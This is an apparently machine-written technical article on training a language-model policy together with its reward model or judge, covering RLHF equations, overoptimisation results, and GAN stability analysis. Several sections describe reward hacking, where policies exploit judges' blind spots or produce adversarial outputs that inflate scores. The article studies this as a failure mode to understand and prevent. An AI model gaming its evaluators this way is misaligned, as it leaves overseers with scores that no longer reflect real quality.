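# Training a policy together with its reward model or judge: when the pair converges, cycles or drifts

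## What it means to train a policy and its judge together

Developers often improve a language model with reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a second system scores the answers, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The scoring system is the judge, which may be a reward model that outputs a number, a discriminator that separates the policy's answers from an expert's, or a language model asked for a verdict. In the simplest setup, developers train the judge once and freeze it. In co-training, they keep updating the judge during the run on data that the policy helps produce, so a change in either system changes what the other is trained to do.

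*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) builds a small loop of this kind for mathematics. The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, writes 16 answers to a problem. A reward model takes the problem, a reference answer and each attempt, and scores the attempt between 0 and 1. The algorithm shifts the policy towards the attempts that scored above the group's average. In the same training step, a rule-based checker picks out an attempt with the right final answer, and a helper language model rewrites it to end in a wrong one. The reward model trains on this pair until it scores the correct version higher. Both the policy and the judge have therefore changed slightly by the next batch of problems.

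### The standard pieces

Many reward models learn from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The Bradley-Terry model links those choices to scores. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

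where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A gap of one point means that the higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time, and a gap of two points means 88%. Training picks the parameters $\phi$ that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

with $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. This has a practical consequence for anyone who retrains a judge: average rewards from before and after the retraining sit on different scales until someone recentres them.

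The policy, with parameters $\theta$, then trains to maximise

$$J(\theta,\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the policy $\pi_\theta$ has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, the penalty holds the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-reward answers. For a fixed reward the best policy has a closed form:

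$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The exponential deserves attention, because it acts on the judge's errors as well as on its correct verdicts. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that the judge overrates one kind of answer by half a point. At the optimum, the odds of that answer against a correctly scored one are then $e^{5}$, or about 148 times, higher than they should be.

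Three algorithms for this step are common in the literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), makes well-scored answers more likely in small steps. It clips the ratio of new to old probabilities to remove the incentive for larger changes in a single update. PPO estimates a baseline with an extra network. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and Hong and colleagues used, replaces that network with the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, solves the closed form for $r$ and substitutes the result into the Bradley-Terry loss. The policy then trains directly on the comparisons, with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of a separate reward model.

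### Why a frozen judge fails

Hong and colleagues also ran their experiment with the reward model frozen. The frozen model was good by ordinary standards, with 89% accuracy on a benchmark of maths answers. The policy's training reward climbed almost to the maximum of 1.0, but around step 120 its accuracy on MATH500, a standard test set, fell from 58% to below 52%. Training with a frozen reward model also lowered the average score of a second policy, Llama-3.2-1B, on five maths benchmarks from 38.5% to 24.8%. With an updated reward model, it reached 42.7%. Using the rule-based checker alone as the reward gave 42.2%, only half a point less, so the updates mattered mainly because they prevented the collapse.

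Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimisation: the judge's score rises and true quality does not follow. The classic measurement dates from 2022. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed more quality labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the human. This "gold" judge labelled 100,000 comparisons. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels, and a policy then trained against one of the small judges while the researchers tracked its gold score on the side. The gold score rose at first and later fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curve for reinforcement learning fitted

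$$R_{\mathrm{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the judge. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and by about 2.7 times that distance the policy is no better than when it started. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and so a later peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the policy producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Under simple assumptions, selecting answers by a score that is quality plus independent noise still raises quality, though by less than the score suggests. For quality to fall, the policy has to produce kinds of answers that the training data did not cover. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, so the reward model learns that longer is better without limit, and the policy soon writes answers far longer than any in the data.

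A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, but in these runs it did not improve quality at a given distance. Its effect was similar to stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to their settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the set-up with open models and deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty of 0.2 to remove overoptimisation, which considerably reduced final quality. When they combined five reward models and scored answers conservatively, a penalty of 0.01 was enough.

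The same curve appears with newer methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits it to DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it for judges that check answers against written lists of criteria. In one medical experiment, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near training step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

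However, failure is not inevitable. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge that outputs calibrated probabilities stayed accurate as a small policy's answers changed. Across the 25,600 samples in each run, its average reward never exceeded the share of correct answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found severe reward hacking with judges that give a verdict without reasoning first, whereas policies trained against reasoning judges also scored better with a much larger gold judge. But according to *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), such policies scored well partly by producing adversarial outputs, which means that the gold judge was vulnerable to them too.

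### What changes when the judge learns too

The obvious repair is to collect answers from the current policy, label them and retrain the judge, so that it learns about the region the policy has reached. This makes the judge's loss depend on the policy as well. Write $\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi)$ for the loss on answers drawn from $\pi_\theta$. One round of simple gradient training is then

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta J(\theta_t,\phi_t), \qquad \phi_{t+1} = \phi_t - \eta_\phi \nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}(\theta_t,\phi_t),$$

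where $\eta_\theta$ and $\eta_\phi$ are the two learning rates. With a frozen judge, $J$ is an ordinary function of the policy: every policy has one value, however training arrived at it. Once $\phi$ moves, the value of a policy depends on which answers earlier policies happened to produce.

Suppose two runs start with the same policy and the same judge, which overrates padded answers. In the first run, the policy happens to start padding its answers. Labellers mark these down, and the judge learns to do the same. In the second run, the policy starts inventing citations instead. The judge learns to penalise those but still overrates padding, because its training data includes no padded answers. A padded answer now earns a low reward in the first run and a high one in the second.

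Labelling the policy's latest answers and retraining the judge on them may not reduce the judge's errors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse a loop in which the policy update treats the judge as static, although the policy's answers will shape the next judge. They show that the policy can exploit the judge's blind spots and that retraining the judge on the resulting answers can reinforce those errors, an outcome they call alignment collapse. Their proofs assume that the reward model has a single best fit to any data set, an assumption that large neural networks do not satisfy. In their small-scale tests, collapse was most likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent true quality, which no amount of labelling could have fixed. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward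 function online*, describe a more deliberate version, in which an agent that learns its reward while optimising it may steer the learning towards a reward that is easier to earn.

Co-training complicates AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Researchers can study a frozen judge to find out what training will favour, but when the judge is also being trained, they have to predict how it and the model will change together to know what the finished model will pursue.

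### Where the judge's information comes from

Co-trained systems differ most in what the judge learns from. Some judges receive fresh labels during the run. In iterated RLHF, people compare the newest policy's answers before each retraining of the reward model, while in the loop of Hong and colleagues a rule-based checker labels the answers. Of the 360 answers their checker accepted, 345 were correct, but it rejected another 204 correct answers, often because of their format. Its rejections were therefore a poor source of incorrect examples, so Hong and colleagues manufactured those instead. The quality of fresh labels depends on how well the labeller can detect flaws in the newest answers. Human labels cover far more tasks than a rule can, but Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a policy may learn to exploit errors in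 human judgement too.

Other systems learn from expert demonstrations. The judge is then a discriminator, as in generative adversarial networks, and the policy earns reward by producing answers that pass for the expert's. No grading is needed, but the judge learns only what experts do, not why it is good. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that demonstrations do not determine a unique reward and that a learner trained on them struggles to outperform the demonstrator. The expert can also be a stronger model. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the student's current answers with a teacher model's to produce a list of criteria. A verifier that is not shown the teacher's answers marks each student answer against the list, and the marks become the reward. The criteria change as the student changes, while the teacher stays fixed.

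In self-rewarding training, the model judges its own outputs. This is cheap and needs no labellers, but nothing in the loop can reveal a mistake that policy and judge share unless the designers add an outside signal (information about quality that comes from neither of them). Without one, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, policy and judge can settle on the same shortcuts.

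### Convergence, cycling and drift

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ask whether repeated retraining resolves overoptimisation, postpones it, or makes it recur in new forms. A training loop can reach a fixed point, which is a pair of policy and judge that the training updates leave unchanged.

- Convergence means that the pair approaches a fixed point. Example: the policy writes short correct proofs, new labels confirm the judge's scores, and each round changes less than the one before.
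- Cycling means that the pair keeps returning close to earlier states without settling. Example: the judge learns to penalise long answers, the policy cuts them until they omit things, the judge learns to penalise omissions, and the answers grow long again.
- Drift means that the judge's score and true quality move steadily apart. Example: the average reward climbs from 0.6 to 0.9 while accuracy on held-out problems slides from 60% to 50%.

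Convergence and cycling are patterns in how the policy and judge change during training, so a designer can look for them in the training logs. Identifying drift requires comparing the judge with something outside the loop, so a designer can't detect it from recorded rewards alone. A loop can also drift for a while and then converge at a point where quality is poor.

Such a bad fixed point is easy to construct. Suppose that answers of style B are better than answers of style A, but the judge wrongly scores A one point higher, and that the reference policy produces both equally often. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy writes B about once in 22,000 answers. Wolf and colleagues collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts per round, with two answers to each, so B would appear about once every eleven rounds. Nearly all the new labels would compare two A answers. If training on these labels doesn't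 change the judge's scores for A relative to B, the error persists, and the training curves are flat because neither the policy nor the judge is changing.

The general theory of retraining makes the same distinction. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies models whose deployment changes the data they are next trained on. It calls a model stable if it is the best fit to the data that results from its own deployment, and optimal if no other model, once deployed, would do better on the data that resulted. Retraining until the model stops changing finds a stable model, which is generally not the optimal one.

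## Working out whether two coupled learners settle

A fixed point matters to a designer only if training ends up there. The standard test is to imagine moving the policy and judge slightly away from the fixed point, then work out whether the next updates bring them closer to it or push them further away. Researchers have applied this test most thoroughly to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images by training two neural networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real photographs. The generator is a policy and the discriminator is its judge, which makes GANs the best-studied case of co-training.

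With $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $\phi$ for the judge's, as before, both networks train on a single objective:

$$V(\theta,\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[f(D_\phi(G_\theta(z)))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathrm{data}}\big[f(-D_\phi(x))\big], \qquad f(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t}).$$

$G_\theta(z)$ is the image that the generator makes from random input $z$, and $D_\phi$ is the discriminator's output. The discriminator raises $V$ by giving generated images high outputs and real images low ones, so a high output means that an image is probably fake. The generator lowers $V$, which makes this a zero-sum game. At the desired fixed point, the generator reproduces the distribution of real images, and the discriminator outputs 0 on all of them, meaning that each image is equally likely to be real or generated.

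### The Jacobian test

Put the two sets of parameters into one vector, $\omega = (\theta,\phi)$. The joint gradient field $v(\omega)$ is the direction in which training pushes the pair from that point. In a GAN it is $(-\nabla_\theta V,\ \nabla_\phi V)$, and in the reward-model loop of the previous section it is $(\nabla_\theta J,\ -\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L})$. If both learners step at the same moment with learning rate $h$, then

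$$\omega_{t+1} = \omega_t + h\,v(\omega_t).$$

The field is zero at a fixed point $\omega^*$. Near $\omega^*$, it is approximately $M(\omega-\omega^*)$, where $M$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each component of the field changes with each parameter. One training step therefore multiplies the displacement $\omega-\omega^*$ by approximately $I + hM$.

The eigenvalues of $M$ determine what happens under repeated multiplication. For an eigenvalue $-a + ib$, each step rescales the corresponding part of the displacement by

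$$\sqrt{(1-ha)^2 + h^2b^2}.$$

The real part makes the displacement shrink or grow, and the imaginary part makes it rotate. If every eigenvalue has a negative real part ($a > 0$), the pair converges from any nearby starting point, provided each eigenvalue satisfies $h < 2a/(a^2+b^2)$. A single positive real part drives the pair away. If some real parts are zero and the rest are negative, the linear approximation can't determine whether the pair converges.

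Ordinary training with a frozen judge has no rotation, because the Jacobian of a single function's gradient is symmetric and has only real eigenvalues. Rotation appears when two learners pursue different objectives, and it can greatly reduce the largest stable learning rate. With an eigenvalue of $-0.001$, training is stable at any learning rate below 2,000, but adding an imaginary part of 0.5 lowers that limit to 0.008. In *The Numerics of GANs*, Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017) identified this as a main reason why GAN training fails. On a toy task with eight small clusters of points, they found that most eigenvalues near the fixed point were very close to the imaginary axis, and ordinary training was still jumping between clusters after 20,000 steps.

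### One parameter each

The same three researchers then reduced the problem to the smallest case that shows it. In the Dirac-GAN, which Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, introduced, every real data point is the number 0. The policy has one parameter and always outputs $\theta$. The judge also has one parameter and gives the number $x$ the output $\phi x$. The objective becomes $f(\theta\phi)$ plus a constant, and the field is

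$$v(\theta,\phi) = \big(-f'(\theta\phi)\,\phi,\ \ f'(\theta\phi)\,\theta\big).$$

The only fixed point is $\theta = \phi = 0$, where the policy is right and the judge is indifferent. The Jacobian there is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -f'(0) \\ f'(0) & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $\pm i f'(0)$. For the logistic loss above, $f'(0) = 1/2$. Both real parts are zero, so the test doesn't decide, but a direct calculation does. In continuous time, the idealised case of infinitely small steps, the rate of change of $\tfrac12(\theta^2+\phi^2)$ is $-f'\theta\phi + f'\theta\phi = 0$. The pair stays at a constant distance from the fixed point and circles it forever.

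Suppose that $\theta$ starts above 0. The judge steepens its slope $\phi$, which pushes the policy down towards 0. The slope is steepest when the policy reaches 0, so the policy overshoots. The judge then flattens its slope and reverses it, which pushes the policy back up until it overshoots again. The objective has no term that flattens the judge's slope once the policy is correct.

Real training takes finite steps. With simultaneous updates, each step multiplies the distance from the fixed point by $\sqrt{1+h^2f'(0)^2}$ in the linearised system. At a learning rate of $h = 0.1$, this factor is 1.00125, so the distance grows roughly 3.5-fold over 1,000 steps (about eight turns). A smaller learning rate slows the growth but doesn't stop it. At $h = 0.01$, the same eight turns take 10,000 steps, and the distance grows by 13%. Mescheder and colleagues prove that the distance also rises at every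 step in the full nonlinear system, whatever the learning rate.

### Taking turns

Many training programs update the two networks in turn, so the judge responds to the policy's new parameters. This removes the outward spiral. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain the difference geometrically. The continuous path is a circle, and a simultaneous step follows the tangent, so it always lands outside the circle. An alternating step moves $\theta$ with $\phi$ fixed and then $\phi$ with $\theta$ fixed. Each half-step slides points sideways without changing the area of any region, as pushing a deck of cards askew leaves its volume unchanged.

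A process that preserves area can't pull a whole neighbourhood of starting points into one fixed point. In the linearised Dirac-GAN, the updates also conserve $\theta^2 + \phi^2 - c\,\theta\phi$, where $c = hf'(0)$. This quantity is close to the squared distance from the fixed point, so the pair doesn't spiral outward either. At $h = 0.1$ it moves on an ellipse about 2.5% longer than it is wide. Giving the judge several updates for each policy update changes the shape of the orbit, but the pair still cycles. Mescheder and colleagues found that using different learning rates for the two learners didn't help either.

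When two learners circle an equilibrium, the average of their positions tends towards it. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) proves that with alternating updates, the error in this average is proportional to $1/T$ after $T$ steps. The result covers two-player zero-sum games whose payoffs are linear in each player's strategy and whose equilibrium gives every option some probability. For simultaneous updates, the paper's numerical analysis suggests a slower rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. But developers usually deploy the last iterate, not the average, and the guarantee on averages does not hold for neural networks. According to *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* (Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues, 2017), that guarantee depends on an objective that is convex for one player and concave for the other. Without this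 property, training may cycle or settle in a bad local equilibrium.

### Damping the judge

A cure is to give the judge a reason to go flat. A zero-centred gradient penalty charges the discriminator for the squared slope of its output with respect to its input. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is $\phi$, so the penalty is $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\phi^2$, and the Jacobian gains an entry:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -f'(0) \\ f'(0) & -\gamma \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mu = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - f'(0)^2}.$$

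With $\gamma = 0.2$ the eigenvalues are $-0.1 \pm 0.49i$. At $h = 0.1$ each simultaneous step now multiplies the distance to the fixed point by about 0.991, so after 1,000 steps about 1/7,000 of the original distance remains. To converge, the penalty must outweigh the outward push from finite steps, which in this example requires $\gamma > h f'(0)^2 = 0.025$.

More damping speeds up convergence only until $\gamma = 2f'(0) = 1$, where the rotation disappears and the system behaves like ordinary optimisation. Beyond that, convergence slows again. With $\gamma = 5$ the slower of the two eigenvalues is about $-0.05$, so the pair takes longer to settle than with $\gamma = 0.2$, because the damping keeps the judge's tilt so small that the policy gets little signal about which way to move.

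Mescheder and colleagues checked other published remedies this way and extended the analysis to larger networks. The table gives their results. Data with a "density" spread out through the space, whereas natural images probably lie on a thin surface inside it. "Slope" is the gradient of the judge's output with respect to the image.

| Method | What it changes | Converges locally if data have a density | Converges locally in general |
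|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised GAN | Nothing | Yes | No |
| Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) | Uses $f(t)=t$ and caps the judge's slope | No | No |
| WGAN-GP | Pulls the slope towards 1 | No | No |
| DRAGAN | Pulls the slope near real data towards a constant | Yes | No |
| Instance noise | Adds random noise to real and generated images | Yes | Yes |
| Consensus optimisation | Charges both learners for large gradients | Yes | Yes |
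| Weighted zero-centred penalty | Pulls the slope towards 0, with extra weighting | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty on real data only | Pulls the slope on real images towards 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty on generated data only | Pulls the slope on generated images towards 0 | Yes | Yes |

A "No" entry means only that the method does not always converge. WGAN-GP, for example, produced good images in practice, for reasons Mescheder and colleagues left open. In the analysis, it may not converge because its penalty pushes the judge's slope towards 1 even when the policy is already right, so the judge keeps moving the policy. Kim, Park and Hwang (2018), in *Local Stability and Performance of Simple Gradient Penalty μ-Wasserstein GAN*, prove that a penalty on the squared slope makes Wasserstein GANs locally stable as well. The survey *Image Generation Models* (2026) still lists noise and zero-centred penalties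 as the two ways to ensure local convergence.

### When the data supply the damping

An unregularised GAN can converge without any penalty if the data are right for it. Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, prove this under four conditions:

- The policy can reproduce the data exactly, and the judge outputs 0 on all of it when that happens. (An alternative version drops the exact match but requires a judge that is linear in its parameters.)
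- The loss is curved at the fixed point, with $f''(0) < 0$ and $f'(0) \neq 0$.
- Any small change to either network either makes a detectable difference or makes none at all. Different parameter settings that produce the same behaviour therefore do no harm.
- Every policy close to the fixed point can produce exactly the same set of outputs as the real data. Statisticians call this set the support of a distribution.

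Their Jacobian, with the policy's parameters listed first, has the form

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -f'(0)\,K_{DG}^{\top} \\ f'(0)\,K_{DG} & 2f''(0)\,K_{DD} \end{pmatrix}.$$

$K_{DG}$ measures how strongly each learner's update responds to the other. $K_{DD}$ measures how much the judge's output on real data changes with its parameters. The policy's own block is zero because a judge that outputs 0 everywhere gives every policy the same score. All the damping comes from the judge's block, and the policy settles only because it is coupled to a judge that settles.

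For the Dirac-GAN's judge, $K_{DD}$ is the average of $x^2$ over the real data. All the real data sit at 0, so this average is 0 and there is no damping, even though the loss is curved. The example breaks the condition on supports because as soon as the policy moves, it produces an output that the real data never contain. If real and generated outputs overlap, a judge with a steep slope makes confident mistakes, which raise its loss. Instance noise creates such an overlap. As long as the eigenvalues are complex, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives them real part $f''(0)\sigma^2$, so with the logistic loss $\sigma = 0.63$ provides the same damping as the penalty of 0.2. The Wasserstein loss is linear, so $f''(0) = 0$ and there is no damping however much the data overlap. Nagarajan and Kolter show that training with this loss can cycle indefinitely.

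### A reward model is not an opponent

This theory applies fairly directly to a discriminator that tells a language model's answers from an expert's, but not to a reward model fitted to labels. The reward model's loss measures how badly it predicts the labellers' choices, and giving the policy low scores does not in itself reduce that loss. If the policy writes a better answer and the labellers say so, the reward goes up and the reward model's loss can go down too, so the game is not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, no eigenvalue has a positive real part at a point where neither player can improve by a small change. Mescheder and colleagues note in their 2017 paper that this does not always hold in general two-player games. The policy and reward model can therefore each be at their own optimum while the pair is unstable.

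For one policy parameter and one judge parameter, the Jacobian of the reward-model loop is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} \partial^2 J/\partial\theta^2 & \partial^2 J/\partial\theta\,\partial\phi \\ -\partial^2 \mathcal{L}/\partial\phi\,\partial\theta & -\partial^2 \mathcal{L}/\partial\phi^2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -d_\theta & c_\theta \\ c_\phi & -d_\phi \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries $d_\theta$ and $d_\phi$ are the damping of each learner, meaning how strongly it returns to its own optimum when the other stands still. The coupling $c_\theta$ is the effect of a change in the judge on the policy's update, and $c_\phi$ is the effect of a change in the policy on the judge's update. Both eigenvalues have negative real parts exactly when

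$$d_\theta + d_\phi > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad d_\theta\, d_\phi > c_\theta\, c_\phi.$$

In a zero-sum game $c_\phi = -c_\theta$, so the product of the couplings is never positive. If neither learner has negative damping, a little positive damping in either one is then enough for the pair to settle. *Towards a Better Understanding and Regularization of GAN Training Dynamics* (2018) similarly finds that, in a simple GAN, regularising only the generator gives the same local convergence as regularising only the discriminator.

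With a label-fitted judge, the couplings can have any sign. The best case is a judge that can represent the labellers' preferences exactly. At the fixed point it predicts the right probability for every pair of answers, so its average error on each pair is zero, and the overall average stays at zero when the policy changes the mix of pairs. Then $c_\phi = 0$ and the eigenvalues are $-d_\theta$ and $-d_\phi$, so there is no rotation. The judge settles independently of the policy, and the policy then settles in response to the judge.

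The pair can become unstable when the judge can't represent those preferences. For example, a judge might be able to measure length but not thoroughness. Among short answers the two are unrelated, but among long answers the thorough ones tend to be the longest. Training on labels from a wordier policy therefore makes the judge value length more, and the policy's answers then get longer. Both couplings are now positive. With $d_\theta = 0.1$, $d_\phi = 0.2$ and couplings of 0.2 each, the eigenvalues are about $0.06$ and $-0.36$, so the pair moves away from the fixed point without oscillating. This is the local version of the alignment collapse that Gauthier and colleagues describe. If the sign of one coupling is reversed, so that the judge values length less as the policy grows wordier, the pair spirals inwards.

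### Where the damping comes from in a language-model loop

Consider a policy that writes one of two answers, A with probability $\pi$ and B otherwise. Let $\theta$ be the log-odds of A, and let $\phi$ be the judge's score for A minus its score for B. Labellers see two sampled answers at a time and prefer A to B with probability $\sigma(g)$, so $g$ is the true gap in quality. The objectives of the previous section then give

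$$v = \Big(\pi(1-\pi)\big[\phi - \beta(\theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big],\ \ 2\pi(1-\pi)\big[\sigma(g) - \sigma(\phi)\big]\Big).$$

At the fixed point the judge is right ($\phi = g$), and the damping terms are $d_\theta = \beta\,\pi(1-\pi)$ and $d_\phi = 2\pi(1-\pi)\,\sigma(g)(1-\sigma(g))$. The KL penalty damps the policy and the labels damp the judge, but both terms contain the factor $\pi(1-\pi)$, which measures how varied the policy's answers are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) derives a related formula for policies with a separate parameter for every possible answer. In that formula, the rate of change of an answer's probability is multiplied by the probability itself, so the policy is slow to adopt answers it rarely writes.

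How quickly the pair settles depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose the true gap is one point, the reference policy writes A and B equally often, and $h = 0.1$. With $\beta = 1$, the final policy writes A 73% of the time, and the slower of the two learners halves its remaining error about every 90 steps. With $\beta = 0.1$, the final policy writes B as rarely as in the previous section's example of a bad fixed point, and halving the error takes about 1.5 million steps. The fixed point passes the Jacobian test in both cases, but in the second the pair would look motionless anywhere near it.

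Designers can add damping directly, but the penalty used in GANs can bias a reward model. In a GAN the ideal judge is flat, so a penalty that pulls it towards flatness doesn't move the fixed point. A reward model is supposed to score some answers higher than others, so the same penalty does move it. With the Dirac-GAN's penalty of 0.2 added to the two-answer example at $\beta = 1$, the judge settles on a gap of about 0.35 when the true gap is 1. Penalising changes from the previous round's judge slows the judge down without this bias, because the penalty vanishes once the judge stops changing.

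On the policy's side, a larger KL penalty increases $d_\theta$ but also keeps the policy nearer to its reference. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, found a KL term effective when RLHF training collapsed early. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, a set of stabilising measures extended stable training from 350 steps to 950, while training with a 72-billion-parameter reward model was stable without them. This supports the analysis only loosely, because the report attributes the instability to noisy or unfamiliar rewards, a different mechanism from rotation.

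### What happens away from the fixed point

A Jacobian describes how training behaves only near an equilibrium, and training starts further away. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on images of three handwritten digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations. A gradient penalty on real images alone guarantees local convergence, but training diverged before it got close enough for the guarantee to apply, and varying the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 did not help. The judge's slope on generated images exploded, because a penalty on real images hardly constrains the judge on generated ones while the two still look very different. Penalising the slope on both kinds of image made training stable. With the standard GAN loss, the generated images still covered only 693 of the 1,000 combinations, and covering them all required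 a loss that compares each generated image with a real one.

Training can also settle into a pattern that contains no fixed point. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, call these patterns spurious attractors and construct them with two parameters. One example takes the game $\theta\phi$, in which undamped learners circle, and adds a term a hundredth of its size:

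$$\Phi(\theta,\phi) = \theta\phi + 0.01\left(\tfrac12\phi^2 - \tfrac14\phi^4\right).$$

The extra term pushes the pair outwards near the centre and pulls it back in farther out. The two effects balance close to a circle of radius 1.15, and pairs that start on either side of it end up there. The simplest remedies for cycling, such as looking one step ahead before updating, work for the pure game $\theta\phi$, but with the extra term the pair still cycles around this circle. Averaging over the run doesn't fix this either, because the average can settle at a point that isn't a fixed point.

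In a second example by Hsieh and colleagues, the solution passes the Jacobian test, with eigenvalues whose real parts are about $-0.045$. But an unstable cycle surrounds the solution and repels runs that start outside it, so they are very unlikely to reach the solution. Adam, the optimiser that most developers use, failed on both examples. Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether such cycles occur in large-scale training and do not claim that cycles are the main cause of failure in GANs.

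Newer algorithms can solve these small problems. *Solving Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems exhibiting Weak Minty Solutions* (2022) uses an adaptive step size to get past the repelling cycle, where methods with small fixed steps fail. Pethick, Latafat and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping limit cycles*, prove convergence from any starting point for a class of problems on which many existing algorithms cycle. Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues (2022), in *STay-ON-the-Ridge*, give a method that always reaches a local equilibrium if the objective is smooth. At the time, no method based on gradient descent had this guarantee in the general case. But their method needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a model with billions of parameters.

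The analysis so far uses exact gradients, but real training estimates them from a batch of answers, which adds sampling noise. With random errors of standard deviation 1 in both gradients, the linearised damped Dirac-GAN at $h = 0.1$ never comes to rest and wanders at a typical distance of about 1.1 from the fixed point. Reducing $h$ to 0.01 lowers this distance to about 0.3, but the pair then needs ten times as many steps to approach the fixed point. Without damping, the distance has no such limit. Alternating updates that would otherwise trace a closed orbit drift outwards at random, and a pair that starts at the centre is typically 4.5 away from it after 1,000 steps. Small fluctuations that persist late in a run are therefore compatible with a stable fixed point.

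Text adds further difficulties. In a GAN for images, the generator receives the judge's slope at each pixel, which shows it how to change the picture. A language model chooses from a list of tokens, so it receives no such slope and learns only from the scores of the answers it sampled. The Jacobian still exists, because the probabilities of those answers vary smoothly with the policy's parameters, but the gradient estimates are much noisier. The penalty on the judge's slope also has no direct equivalent for text, because no text lies a tiny distance from another. Designers have to apply such a penalty to the vectors that represent tokens inside the judge, or find another source of damping.

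The condition on supports is also less informative for text. A language model gives every possible string some probability, so its support formally includes anything an expert might write. In practice, two long answers to the same prompt are almost never identical, and a discriminator with enough capacity can separate the samples it sees by details unrelated to quality. Mescheder and colleagues warn about a comparable case in images. When data have a density but concentrate near a thin surface, the real parts of the eigenvalues are negative but very close to zero, and training needs extremely small steps to converge.

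## What happens when the judge's preferences are cyclic

A reward model gives each answer its own score. Many judges instead compare two answers and pick one, and their choices may not fit a single ranking. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Training can then cycle even if the judge stays fixed.

No scalar reward can represent a cyclic preference, because it would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of each choice equal the difference between two scores, so the log-odds must sum to zero around any loop. If the judge prefers each of the three answers to the next 70% of the time, the log-odds sum to about 2.5. A reward model that sees every pair equally often then fits best by giving all three answers the same score, so the policy has nothing to learn from it.

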